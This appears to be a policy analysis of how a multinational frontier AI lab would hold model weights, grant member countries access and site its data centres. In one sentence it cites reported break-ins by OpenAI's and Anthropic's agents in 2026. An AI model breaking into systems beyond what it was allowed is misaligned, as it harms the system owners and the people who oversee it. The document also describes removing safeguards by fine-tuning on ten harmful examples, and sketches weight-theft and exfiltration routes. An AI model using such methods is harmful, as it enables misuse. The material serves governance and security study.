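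A test in 2026 showed that this can work on a small scale. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure area of Google's own cloud. Google could not see the test questions, and AVERI could not see the weights. Measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia put the slowdown from the protection at less than 5%, and the legal agreements and code reviews were the expensive part. But the model was small enough to fit on one chip, some of the code stayed hidden from AVERI, and Google's own services signed the report meant to prove that everything was in order, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A partner would not want the host's companies to sign that report.

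The bigger weakness is physical access, because a host that seized a data centre would have the machines, the power supply and as much time as it wanted. Companies design these protections mainly against a dishonest cloud provider's software, and do not claim that commercial designs can resist somebody who takes the hardware apart. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and that current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

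Engineers can build enclosures that erase the secrets inside when somebody opens them. This is hard to do for AI chips because they need heavy cooling and very fast connections to one another, which require many pipes and cables to pass through the enclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found little evidence in 2024 that such enclosures work in practice, and little independent testing of the protected areas on AI chips. Researchers who tested similar areas on ordinary processors had found many potential vulnerabilities.

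The members could instead divide the model, so that one data centre holds most of the weights and another holds a small but essential part, such as a single layer. Both would have to take part in every answer, so the holder of the small part would have a continuous veto. But *SLIP* (2024) shows that, under a simple division, the holder of the larger part can collect enough inputs and outputs to work out the missing weights by solving equations. Its remedy is for the holder of the small part to add random numbers to the data before sending it, and to remove their effect afterwards. This arrangement slows the model, because data has to travel back and forth for every token (a word or part of a word). If a round trip between continents takes a tenth of a second, the model can produce at most ten tokens a second in each answer, and fewer if each token needs more than one round trip.

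Computing on weights that stay encrypted throughout would solve the problem in principle. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reports that this made models about 100 times slower in research up to 2023. A lab that already needs millions of chips could not operate with that slowdown.

### How well do today's labs protect weights?

The usual standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that defines five security levels. It covers 38 distinct ways to steal weights and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company. A lab at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and one at level 4 should withstand most operations by leading states. Level 5 is meant to protect against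 a state's top-priority operations. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached level 3.

Level 5 is meant to protect against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, according to Thiergart and colleagues, who lead a task force of engineers from AI labs, governments and data-centre companies. Their draft standard, published in March 2026, would cut the lab's network off from the internet, keep the weights in enclaves that run only approved code, and require two authorised people to be present in the secure area at all times. The task force wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

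The draft standard is not well suited to a shared lab. Every site in the network has to meet all the requirements, so a partner could not join with a cheaper building and upgrade it later. Each enclave must also sit inside one building, and large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model in several countries at once.

The draft standard also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who gets past every other defense still cannot send out the weights quickly. A 2-terabyte model, for example, could be copied in 27 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would take 185 days through an outlet limited to 1 megabit a second. That outlet could carry only about 1,000 conversations at once, which is enough for a research team but not for the hospitals of nine countries. The draft is mainly meant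 for a lab that uses its models to do AI research, and a partner would be paying for much wider use.

Because governments would own it, a shared lab could use official security clearances from the start, which would be one advantage over private companies. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet their staff well enough against state spies without government help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's similar finding that stopping theft by determined states may be impossible without such help. However, applicants to a shared lab could look for the member government with the most lenient vetting.

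Companies have promised much less than level 5. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It kept its existing security commitments, known as ASL-3, but turned RAND's level 4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's main author, Holden Karnofsky, does not think standards as high as level 5 are currently possible. Williams and Freund worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

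Anthropic's ASL-3 security commitments cover theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not by states that target Anthropic in particular. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that even these commitments are hard to keep, because they have to cover corporate spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the cloud providers that host the models are a weak point. A country hosting a shared lab would be in the same position as those cloud providers, and would also have an intelligence service.

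Custody of the weights also does not cover the knowledge of how to make them. According to a second RAND report, research insights are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Engineers from nine countries will learn how the lab trains its models, and encryption cannot split that knowledge into shares.

### How long does a stolen model stay valuable?

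The value of a stolen model depends partly on what the thief could download for free. In 2026 the best openly released models are about four months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies with the test. Stealing a model on the day the lab finishes it therefore gives the thief a lead of about four months over the open models, and stealing it three months later gives a lead of about one month. The 185-day theft through the narrow outlet would deliver a model already worse than the free ones.

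Four months is still long enough for a thief to do damage, so elaborate custody may be worth the trouble. The organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had about two months to repair their software before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. A thief with the unprotected model during those two months could have attacked systems that their owners were still fixing. A stolen model might also help the thief build its own next model, which would extend its lead after the stolen model became outdated.

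More importantly, if the bargain worked, open models would fall further behind because of MacAskill's much larger training runs and his limits on training elsewhere. A stolen copy might then remain the second-best model in the world for years. The lab's weights would become more valuable to thieves because the other governments had kept their promises, and custody rules that seem good enough in 2026 could be too weak for that lab.

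The same arithmetic applies to a partner's backup. Suppose the host deposits a new copy with the trustee every three months, and the trustee takes a month to release it. A partner would then receive a copy between one and four months old. At the current lag, a four-month-old copy would be no better than a free model. The treaty should therefore require the host to deposit each new model before anybody uses it, even if that makes the trustee's copy more worth stealing.

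### Sealed machines on foreign soil

The owners of a secret technology have already placed it in another country without handing it over. Urenco's plant near Eunice, New Mexico, has enriched uranium since 2010 under a 1992 agreement between the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. The centrifuges came from Europe as sealed units. The Americans can run the plant and measure what goes in and out, but they may not open the machines to learn how they work. The agreement also limits the plant to peaceful uses. The Europeans had reason to be careful, since A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s.

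This is encouraging for partners because it shows that a superpower can accept a foreign machine on its soil that it may not inspect. The members of a shared lab could ask for a similar arrangement, in which the organisation would own the chips, technicians from several countries would install and service them, and the host would supply land and power but have no right to inspect them.

However, the United States had less to gain from opening a centrifuge than it would from copying a frontier model. It had its own centrifuge designs and could buy enriched uranium elsewhere. Copying a centrifuge also takes years of engineering, as Pakistan found even with the drawings, while somebody who extracts the weights from one sealed computer has a working model the same day.

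A sealed computer could be safer than the New Mexico enrichment plant in one respect. A host that seized the plant could keep the centrifuges running for as long as they lasted. If a host seized a computer whose chips lose their key every day, the chips would stop working within a day unless six founders approved, and the host could not read the model weights.

All of this depends on a seal that partners trust and the host cannot break. Aarne and Petrie think that commercial security designs would often be too weak for use between states. Two groups of countries that distrust each other could each build a security processor and an enclosure, with one group's enclosure inside the other's, so that a hidden weakness in one group's hardware would not expose the weights. Each group might also build the enclosures for the chips that the other group uses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the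 protection might raise the overhead from about 5% to 10%, so the cost need not be prohibitive.

Checking the finished machines is harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one device in every thousand. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But extracting a model may take only one compromised device, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. Random checks can stop someone from secretly building a large training cluster, but they offer almost no protection for the weights.

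Sealed computers could also go to the partners. Each member would have a copy of the model that it could run during a dispute but not read, and the chips would run it only with its safeguards in place. In theory, this solves the problem that the split key leaves open, because a partner could keep using the model after a cut-off without being able to leak it or use it for weapons work. But each government would have the sealed machine in its own building, where its intelligence service could spend years trying to open it. Until independent teams with a state's resources have tried and failed to open such machines, the other members should count every sealed copy as a full copy when they estimate the risk of theft.

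## What access to the models would each member need?

Custody of the model determines who could run it if the other arrangements broke down. Day to day, a partner's hospitals and ministries need enough answers from the current model for the work they want done. The treaty would have to give each member an access tier, a defined level of use that can range from a network connection to the lab's own training methods, and specify the grounds for withdrawing it.

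### Six tiers of access

The lowest tier is API access, meaning use of the models over a network. Belfield's simplest option for a US-led lab offers only this, with users in every member country sending requests to one central service. This suits the lab, which can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. The same control worries partner countries, because the lab could read their ministries' requests, and an order like the one of June 2026 could end the service within a day.

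Guaranteed capacity protects a partner against shortages. Suppose the lab has 1 million chips for inference and demand jumps to 1.5 million, of which the host's users want 800,000. If the host's users are served first, the other members share the remaining 200,000 chips and get 29% of what they asked for. A partner that needs 70,000 chips would get 20,000. With a reservation of 50,000, it could keep most of its services running.

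With national fine-tuning, a member trains the model further on its own material, such as court rulings, medical records or texts in its own language. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) favours a similar division of labour, in which countries pool major training runs but keep national control over applications and deployment. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. In 2023, Qi and other researchers got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with requests it normally refused by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. The lab would therefore have to test each national version before anyone used it.

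Running inference domestically keeps a member's data in the country and shortens delays. Belfield would also let licensed national operators buy the lab's training chips once the lab moved to a newer generation. But hosting the computing domestically does not give a government control over it. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report on Australian strategy, points out that the platform serving Australian government agencies runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and that Amazon will operate the country's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud. These American companies control the computing even when it takes place in Australia, and they remain subject to American law.

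A full copy of the weights removes that dependence only for the current model, which is why Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset". The training recipe (the code, data and know-how behind the model) would let a member with enough chips and engineers build the next one. But sharing the recipe would come close to undoing the promise to forgo a national lab, since it would equip all nine founders to compete with the lab that shared it.

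| Access tier | What it adds for a member | After a cut-off | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network use | Answers from the current model | Service stops at once | Misuse, which the lab can see |
| Guaranteed capacity | A fixed amount of computing power in a shortage | Service stops at once | Almost none |
| National fine-tuning | A version adapted to national data | The adapted version stops too, unless it runs at home | Weaker safeguards |
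| Inference on home soil | Faster service, and data that stays in the country | Depends on who controls the keys and machines | Another site to attack |
| Full copy | Use and alteration without anyone's consent | The current model keeps running, but updates stop | Leaks and secret weapons work |
| Training recipe | The means to build a successor | Work can continue at the member's own pace | New frontier programmes |

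Belfield's other option, the licensed and inspected national operators described earlier, combines home inference with fine-tuning but stops short of a free copy.

In Leicht's proposed lab without the United States, countries that pay for access without full votes would sit "one rung below" the members, though he doesn't specify what access they would get. If members ran the models in their own countries, funders would probably get reserved capacity over the network. That could be a reasonable purchase for a country that has not promised to forgo its own frontier lab. But a funder cannot vote against a cut in its quota, so it needs a better contract than the members do.

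### How the F-35 programme ranks its partners

Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35, the fighter that Belfield uses as an analogy for a US-led lab. Britain contributed about $2 billion and became the only top-level partner. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million for the middle level. Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey each paid between $100 million and $200 million for the lowest level.

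Partners could not buy control of the software, however much they contributed. In 2009 the United States said it would withhold the source code from every partner, including Britain, which had earlier threatened to leave the programme over access to technology. Partners can, however, change the mission data, the library the aircraft uses to recognise radars and other threats. Britain, Australia and Canada set up a joint laboratory for this work, but it is on an American air base in Florida. Israel ranked below all eight partners and still won permission to add some of its own electronic-warfare equipment, so bargaining power seems to have mattered at least as much as formal rank.

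Mission data is roughly comparable to fine-tuning in a shared lab. A partner could adapt the product to its own needs but would still depend on the leading state for updates and spare parts.

Turkey discovered how much that dependence mattered. It planned to buy 100 of the aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 parts for the programme. In 2017 it agreed to buy the Russian S-400 air defence system. The United States handed over Turkey's first F-35s at a ceremony in Texas in 2018 but kept them on American soil, where Turkish pilots were training. The first Russian equipment arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme. The jets never left the United States, although Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion. Replacing Turkish suppliers cost the Pentagon an estimated $500–600 million, which evidently was not enough to change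 the decision.

The Americans had a serious reason, because Russian radars operating alongside the F-35 could have collected data on how to detect it, which would have harmed every country flying the aircraft. A shared lab would need a similar power to suspend a member that let a rival's intelligence service near the models.

Partners could lose access under a loose definition of disloyalty. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the draft, signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not name China, and the wording could cover a joint project among American allies. Reuters could not determine whether Washington would send it. A lab treaty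 should list the dealings that can end a member's access, and an independent panel should check the facts before the access ends.

### Owning a share and holding the product

Iran once owned part of a uranium enrichment plant but never received any enriched uranium from it. The plant belonged to Eurodif, a French-led company with Belgian, Italian and Spanish shareholders. In 1975 Iran took over a stake Sweden had given up. Iran held 40% of a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif, an indirect share of 10%. It also lent $1 billion towards construction and had a right to a tenth of the output.

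After the revolution of 1979, the new Iranian government cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It later asked for the uranium. France refused, arguing that the contract had lapsed. The dispute lasted until a settlement in 1991, when France finished repaying the loan with interest. Iran kept its shares. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

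Iran had broken its side of the bargain first, so this is not a clear case of betrayal, and the European shareholders did get their fuel. But Iran's legal remedy returned its money more than a decade late. A government that recovered its contribution to a shared AI lab after ten years would have had no access to the models during that time.

Britain has a much better arrangement for its Trident missiles. It owns 58 missiles, though not specific ones, in a pool that the United States maintains at Kings Bay, Georgia. British submarines collect missiles there, carry British-built warheads, and can launch on the prime minister's order without American consent. But Britain depends on the United States for maintenance and supply. A cross-party British commission concluded in 2014 that the force would probably last months rather than years if American cooperation stopped completely.

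The equivalent for a shared lab would be a current model running on sealed machines in each partner's territory, with new versions arriving from a common pool. A cut-off would stop the updates but leave the partner with a working model while it negotiated or looked for another supplier. This is probably the least a government that has forgone a national programme should accept for hospitals, power grids and defence. Reserved capacity over the network would be enough for most other users.

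Britain got these terms from an unusually strong position, however. A 1958 American law allowed the United States to share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons. Britain qualified because it had built a bomb after the Americans ended nuclear cooperation. A partner that gives up its own programme cannot earn access that way, so it has to secure the terms before it signs.

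### Which functions would the lab withhold?

The lab may not want some or all members to use a frontier model for certain tasks. Help with biological and chemical weapons is the easiest to rule out, because treaties prohibit all nine of MacAskill's proposed founders from making them. Vaccine research uses some of the same knowledge, though, so the lab would need a way to let approved laboratories use the model for this research.

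Nuclear weapons design is different because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, to help countries such as Germany or Japan make them. An American-led lab that answered a German ministry's questions about warheads could put the United States in breach. The lab could refuse this work for every member without depriving the nuclear-armed ones of much, because they have their own weapons laboratories.

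Members would disagree most over access to the models' cyberattack capabilities. An engineer has to find a flaw in a hospital's software before repairing it, and an attacker could use the same discovery. If the models were barred from all such work, members would be unable to defend themselves against countries whose models had no such limits.

In 2026 developers dealt with this by restricting who could use their models. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Merchant notes that OpenAI limited a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users. On 26 June, Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and more than 100 companies and institutions got access (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model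 Mythos to some US companies*, 2026).

The results were uneven for allies. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their preview version while the order shut out the EU's cybersecurity agency. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Washington as deciding which NATO allies could use the most capable cyber models. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access even after the controls ended. *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* (HeadTopics) reported that in November, priority access for America's closest intelligence allies was still only a proposal from Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman.

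A defence ministry wants the restricted functions because its opponents will use them. Its cyber command has to test national networks against the strongest available attacks, and it may want to attack an enemy's networks in a war. The ministry will also resist limits that somebody else sets, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far it may go. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company asked for two exceptions in its contract, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply chain risk. The courts blocked one such designation and upheld another. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies in its classified systems.

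The Pentagon could withstand that quarrel because it had eight alternatives. A partner that had forgone its own frontier AI lab would have none at the same level, and a lab that refused its military requests would give it a strong reason to restart a national programme in secret. The reason would be stronger if the host's agencies could use functions that partners could not. The lab should therefore withhold from the host whatever it withholds from partners for safety.

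### Refusing requests or supervising them

Simple withholding takes few resources and works without inspectors as long as the lab holds the weights. But it also blocks legitimate work, and it cannot stop a member that has an unsealed copy from retraining the model to comply.

The alternative is to allow sensitive uses under supervision. A ministry could name the people who may use the model for cyber work, and the machine would record every session. The lab could store a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the record. The ministry could then keep its records at home but could not change them undetected. Inspectors would read a random sample.

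Suppose the inspectors read 1% of all sessions. If an attack on another member takes 200 sessions, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If a single answer is enough to do the damage, the chance is 1%. Sampling can therefore deter a long hacking campaign but offers little protection against a request for a weapon recipe. This suggests that the lab should refuse requests where one answer could be disastrous and supervise work where harm takes many steps.

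Ministries would object, with some justification, to inspectors reading about their targets. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem with "managed access", which lets a state cover unrelated papers and equipment during an inspection. Members could also keep the session records encrypted under a split key and open the full set only after a formal complaint. But if opening them required the accused government's consent, that government could block their use as evidence.

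Supervision works only if the ministry using the model cannot bypass it. This is fairly easy to ensure when the ministry uses the model over a network. When the model runs in the member's own country, it depends on the sealed hardware described earlier, which nobody has yet shown can withstand a determined state. Until somebody does, the lab could let members run an ordinary version at home and offer the strongest cyber functions only through its own supervised service. A defence ministry would dislike this because the host might see its work, so the service should run at a site that several members staff together.

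### Terms that would make access dependable

A partner promised a tier of access also needs assurance that the promise will hold during a shortage or dispute. Merchant's terms for Australia cover most of what a partner should ask for: the same capabilities that American users get, timely releases, reserved capacity, continuity and fair prices. Her terms are for deals with companies and the US government, but a shared lab's treaty could make them binding on all its members.

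Equal release dates matter most for models that find software flaws, because a government that gets such a model two months late has to defend its networks against people who already have it. The treaty should count use by the host's own agencies as a release. Otherwise the host could call its early use "testing" and keep each new model to itself indefinitely. If a government has to test a model before general use, experts from every member should take part in the test.

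Reserved capacity should be a fixed quantity, measured in chips or in computing power per day. If it were a percentage of inference capacity, it would shrink whenever the lab moved chips from inference to training, which the leading state might prefer. Partners could sell capacity they do not need back to the lab, so a generous reservation would not waste hardware.

Notice periods give a partner time to adapt. If a health service needs three months to move its work to another model, the lab should give at least 90 days' notice before it reduces that country's access. The lab cannot wait that long to deal with a dangerous fault, so the treaty needs an emergency exception, which a host would be tempted to abuse. As a safeguard, the treaty could require every emergency stop to apply equally to all members, including the host's own agencies. The host would then suffer from an unnecessary stop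 and have a reason to end it quickly. Once American organisations had Mythos 5 back, the pressure to restore it for foreign ones presumably fell.

The Eurodif settlement suggests that penalties are weaker than they look. Patell and Guest also point out that a state made much richer by AI may barely notice a fine. A penalty in kind would be harder to ignore. The host might owe the partner two days of its own reserved computing power for each day of wrongful interruption, or the trustee might release the escrowed copy of the model. Only the escrowed copy would work without the host's cooperation, because a host willing to break the treaty could also refuse to hand over the computing power.

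All these terms fail if the host's export law overrides them. A company's contract usually excuses it from obligations that its government forbids it to meet. The host government must therefore sign the agreement itself and exempt the other members from its export controls in advance. Merchant cites a partial precedent in AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The United States certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, and Australia then qualified for defence trade without individual licences. Merchant wants the same treatment for frontier models.

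The exemption should also be independent of other disputes. Merchant recounts that the United States made its technology agreement with Britain conditional on progress on unrelated trade issues, which allowed it to suspend the agreement when the two governments disagreed. Reserved chips would be of little use to a partner whose access to AI depended on its food standards.

### Could countries trade computing power for access instead?

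If access is what matters, a government might get it without joining a shared lab or giving anything up. In a compute-for-access deal, a country quickly approves and connects large data centres for an American developer, and the developer guarantees it access to its models. Leicht, who explained the idea in an 80,000 Hours interview, thinks a country offering about a gigawatt within one to two years could reasonably ask for the same models as the American commercial market, on the same terms.

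If Washington blocked Australian customers, a developer that depends on data centres in Australia would lose those data centres or default on its contracts, so it would lobby Washington for an exception. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government for this reason, and because governments tend to bring other disputes into negotiations. Merchant would make deals with both. She wants Australia to host training as well as inference, because a developer could not easily move so much scarce hardware.

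The leverage could be substantial. A site planned for Anthropic in Queensland would have a computing load of 1.44 gigawatts. By Leicht's figures for chips and power, that would support roughly 700,000 to 900,000 advanced chips, about a quarter of the number he thinks a major American lab has on order.

But Leicht acknowledged in the interview that no existing deal includes such a guarantee, and most were not designed to. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* distinguishes broad agreements such as Stargate UAE, which supplies enough chips for nearly any purpose, from narrower ones such as Stargate UK, which supports particular uses. Leicht told Reed that the Emirates had trouble getting permission to import the chips at all, so they were in no position to demand more.

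Governments may also be unable to deliver the data centres. Of nearly 600 public submissions on the Queensland site, 595 opposed it or asked for a delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents*. On 27 November the state government barred the local council from deciding on the project for 60 working days, according to Exame's *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026). This pushes the decision into 2027. Delays make the offer less attractive to a developer that wants power within two years.

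The United States can also restrict the hardware. The law firm Dechert's note *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that an American rule of 19 November extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Merchant lists the four Asian countries among those hosting substantial AI infrastructure, but a data centre gives its host no leverage over a developer until the chips arrive.

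Reed objected that labs would be powerless if the US government decided to cut off access in a real crisis. Leicht replied that the June order did not breach parity, because the public model disappeared for Americans too. He regards the deals mainly as insurance against falling behind economically. He thinks hosting data centres would help countries only a little in getting the restricted cyber models or the same access as the US government, and that they would also have to meet shared security standards, including on ties with China. This is a fair defence of the deals, but he concedes that they do not cover the functions a defence ministry cares about most. The staggered return of Mythos 5 did breach parity for those functions.

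Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, object instead that access gives a country no say in how a developer trains and tests its models or how fast it develops them. They point to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and similar ones by Anthropic's models, and argue that a country with perfect access would have shared that risk without being able to reduce it. They prefer a partnership of bridge powers, though they concede that it would not produce chips and that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States.

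Compute-for-access deals still make a shared lab harder to justify, because they give a partner a better alternative. In the invented example from earlier, a partner with a national programme worth a net 10 would join the lab if it thought the other members had a better than 56% chance of keeping their word. If it could instead get an access deal worth a net 40, after allowing for the risk that Washington interferes, it should join only if it thought that chance was above 72%.

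A country that mainly wants its companies to keep up with American ones should probably take the access deal and keep its freedom to build later. The deal suits a country less if it needs the models for defence or wants a say in how the lab makes them. The deal may also stop being available. Developers grant access because they compete for customers and data centres, but under MacAskill's plan a single project would do nearly all frontier training. Countries outside the project would then have one supplier, which would have far less reason to bargain.

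## Where should the data centres be, and who can switch them off?

A partner can use its reserved capacity only while the chips that supply it are running, and the government of the country where those chips are located controls the police, the courts and the power lines around the data centre. Moving the data centres out of the United States solves only part of the problem, because American companies design most of the chips and the US government can stop their sale.

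### What a host government can do

The June 2026 order showed that a host can cut off foreign users and foreign staff with a letter, without sending an official into a data centre.

Congress may widen this power. According to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for using American technology over a network, so customers barred from buying American chips could no longer freely rent them instead. A shared lab that rented American computing power while building its own might then need the US government's permission to keep renting.

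A host can also put its own work first. Belfield names the Defense Production Act as the main law Washington might use. The Act lets the government require companies to complete its orders before any others. Such an order could put partners' requests behind the government's, and the lab's contractor could truthfully say it had no choice.

Security screening gives the host power over the lab's staff and its partners' observers. Under Belfield's plan, American agencies would vet the staff. Many American government sites employ only citizens. Vetting can cover an applicant's finances, sexual preferences and drug use, and staff may need approval to attend a conference abroad. A host that ran the vetting could remove a partner's observer by withdrawing their clearance, probably without explaining why.

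Under ordinary criminal law, police with a warrant can copy or remove servers. Prosecutors can question an engineer, who may have to choose between obeying the host country's law and keeping a promise of secrecy to the lab. Soldiers could also occupy the site. An occupation would harm partners most, but it would publicly breach the treaty, so a host would probably try inspections, visa delays and clearance disputes first.

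### How far would immunity help?

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is run jointly by its member states and has legal protections against interference by the two countries that host it. Its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, and it signed an agreement on its legal status with Switzerland in 1955 and later one with France. The police may not enter its premises without its consent, and national courts generally cannot try it or seize its property. Prosecutors cannot pursue its staff for their official work unless CERN lifts their immunity.

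A shared lab with CERN's immunity could refuse warrants and the questioning of its staff. But CERN employs its own physicists and owns its accelerators, whereas the project in MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would hire a company such as OpenAI. An American contractor would remain subject to American law, whatever the organisation's legal status. Immunity would protect the chips and weights only if the organisation owned them, and the engineers only if it employed them.

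American law also gives international organisations less protection than the CERN agreements give CERN. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the International Finance Corporation, that the general statute on international organisations gives them only the immunity that foreign governments have. That immunity does not cover commercial activity, such as selling API access. The same statute lets the president withdraw an organisation's immunities by executive order. A dedicated treaty could grant more immunity, but a later act of Congress could override it within the United States.

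CERN's good record is weak evidence of how a host would treat an AI lab. As Belfield notes, CERN's science has no significant military use, so its hosts have had little reason to break their commitments. Swiss agreements with international organisations also commonly let the government take precautions for national security. A particle accelerator rarely gives the government reason to use that power, but a lab whose models can break into computer networks might do so often.

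Immunity also doesn't guarantee a supply of electricity. In 2022, CERN chose to begin its winter shutdown two weeks early to save power during Europe's energy shortage. A hostile host country could force a similar shutdown by cutting the power, without entering the site. Immunities are still worth having because they would make quiet harassment an open breach of the treaty, but they wouldn't stop a host that had already decided to breach it.

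### Where the proposals would build

Belfield would put all the lab's clusters in the United States. He considered a "virtual" cluster spread over several countries, but thought it would cost more, run less efficiently, be harder to secure and make it harder to convince rivals that the members were not hiding a training run. He was writing in 2024, when developers normally trained a model in data centres close together. Under his plan, partner countries would have to trust the US government with every chip in the lab.

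MacAskill would put half the computing power in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. He gives three reasons for the American half: Washington would insist on something like it, electricity is generally cheaper there, and expansion would be easier. The split protects the partners less than it seems to. He wants training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so if the United States seized the half on its soil, it could still do runs 1.5 to 5 times larger than anyone would otherwise have attempted. To remove that advantage, the American share would have to fall to a third if the planned runs were three times larger, or a tenth if they were ten times larger, and Washington would hardly accept either.

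*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that a lab without the United States as a member should rely as little as possible on computing power that is located in non-member states or foreign-owned. It accepts renting at first but warns that this creates vulnerabilities over time. The lab would start with public machines such as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips, and then add the "gigafactories" that the European Union plans.

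Leicht would choose some hosts because they can build quickly, others because they have room for a lot of hardware, and a few because their treasuries want the investment at home. He mentions renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia, nuclear power in France and Finland, and former industrial zones in Germany. He would also spread the company's offices over several cities, partly to avoid concentrating risk in one jurisdiction. Most of this dispersal is meant to get the chips running sooner, but it would also leave each host with only part of the project.

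### Training one model in several places

Spreading the chips across data centres used to mean splitting the lab into pieces that were each too small to train a frontier model. In ordinary training, thousands of chips process different data at the same time, and each calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results before starting the next step, which may be seconds later. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and a step takes ten seconds, each data centre would need a connection of about 1.6 terabits a second to the others, and one broken link would stop the training run.

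A method called DiLoCo lets each site work alone for longer. Every site starts with the same weights, written *θ*, and trains on its own data for, say, 100 steps. It ends with slightly different weights, *θₘ*. The sites then average how far they have moved, where *M* is the number of sites:

*Δ* = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*)

If a weight starts at 1.00 and three sites finish with it at 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95, they have lowered it by 0.07 on average, so simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.93. DiLoCo also uses the direction of earlier rounds, which gives better models than plain averaging. With one exchange every 100 steps, the connection needs only 16 gigabits a second.

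*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, lets the sites train without waiting for one another. A central program collects updates once a minimum number of sites have reported, gives more weight to those that processed more data, and sends the result back. A site that fails catches up when it returns. In a simulation of hardware failures across 2.4 million chips, the chips did useful work 40% of the time when run as a single group and 86% when split into sixteen. But the team physically used only about a thousand chips, and Wan and colleagues caution that nobody has shown the newer techniques working at the scale of the largest frontier models.

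Under this design, a government that unplugged its own site could not stop the training run, because the other sites would carry on. The country with the central program would see every update and could stop sending them back, so the members should keep a second copy of that program elsewhere. More importantly, every site holds a complete working copy of the model during training, so a host could take the current model from its own site.

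Developers already train models across several sites that one company coordinates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. It found no example of several parties pooling their computing power in one place, which is roughly what Belfield proposes.

*Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), assesses what these methods could do for Europe, using a literature review, expert consultation and estimates of the computing power and electricity required. Its clearest finding is that distributed training eases the shortage of power at any single site. Utilities commit more readily to several smaller sites than to one that needs several gigawatts, and applications can go to different national grids at the same time. Spreading the sites across countries also makes political agreement easier, because more countries get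 the investment.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* similarly suggests that American companies build data centres near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare.

### How much computing power each bloc has

Europe has few AI chips, and distributed training does not add any. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

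| Bloc | October 2025 (*Blueprint*) | Early 2026 (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele) | 2030, planned (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele) |
|---|---|---|---|
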